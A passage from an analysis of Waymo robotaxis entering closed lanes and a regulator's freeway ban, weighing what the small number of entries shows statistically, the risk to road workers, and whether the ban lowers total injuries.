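Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 autumn entries, so they do not appear in a crash rate. But 11 entries are far too few to show that the behaviour is safe. If they were independent, seeing no collisions would rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per entry, with 95% confidence. Several happened together, so the evidence is weaker than that.

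The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers and other drivers may be much safer with these cars on the road, while workers repairing a closed lane face a danger that the cones should have removed. Cars in a fleet are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake. If one person misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in one day.

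It is harder to tell whether the freeway ban reduces harm, because some passengers will instead take a car with a human driver on the same freeway, and others will take a Waymo on slower streets with more pedestrians. If Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes on freeways even with this fault, the ban could increase the total number of injuries. Waymo's overall crash rate cannot show whether it would, since public freeway trips began only in November 2025 and stopped twice in 2026, so most of the distance presumably comes from other roads. The regulator would need the crash rate for freeways alone and the number of closures that the cars passed correctly for each one they entered.
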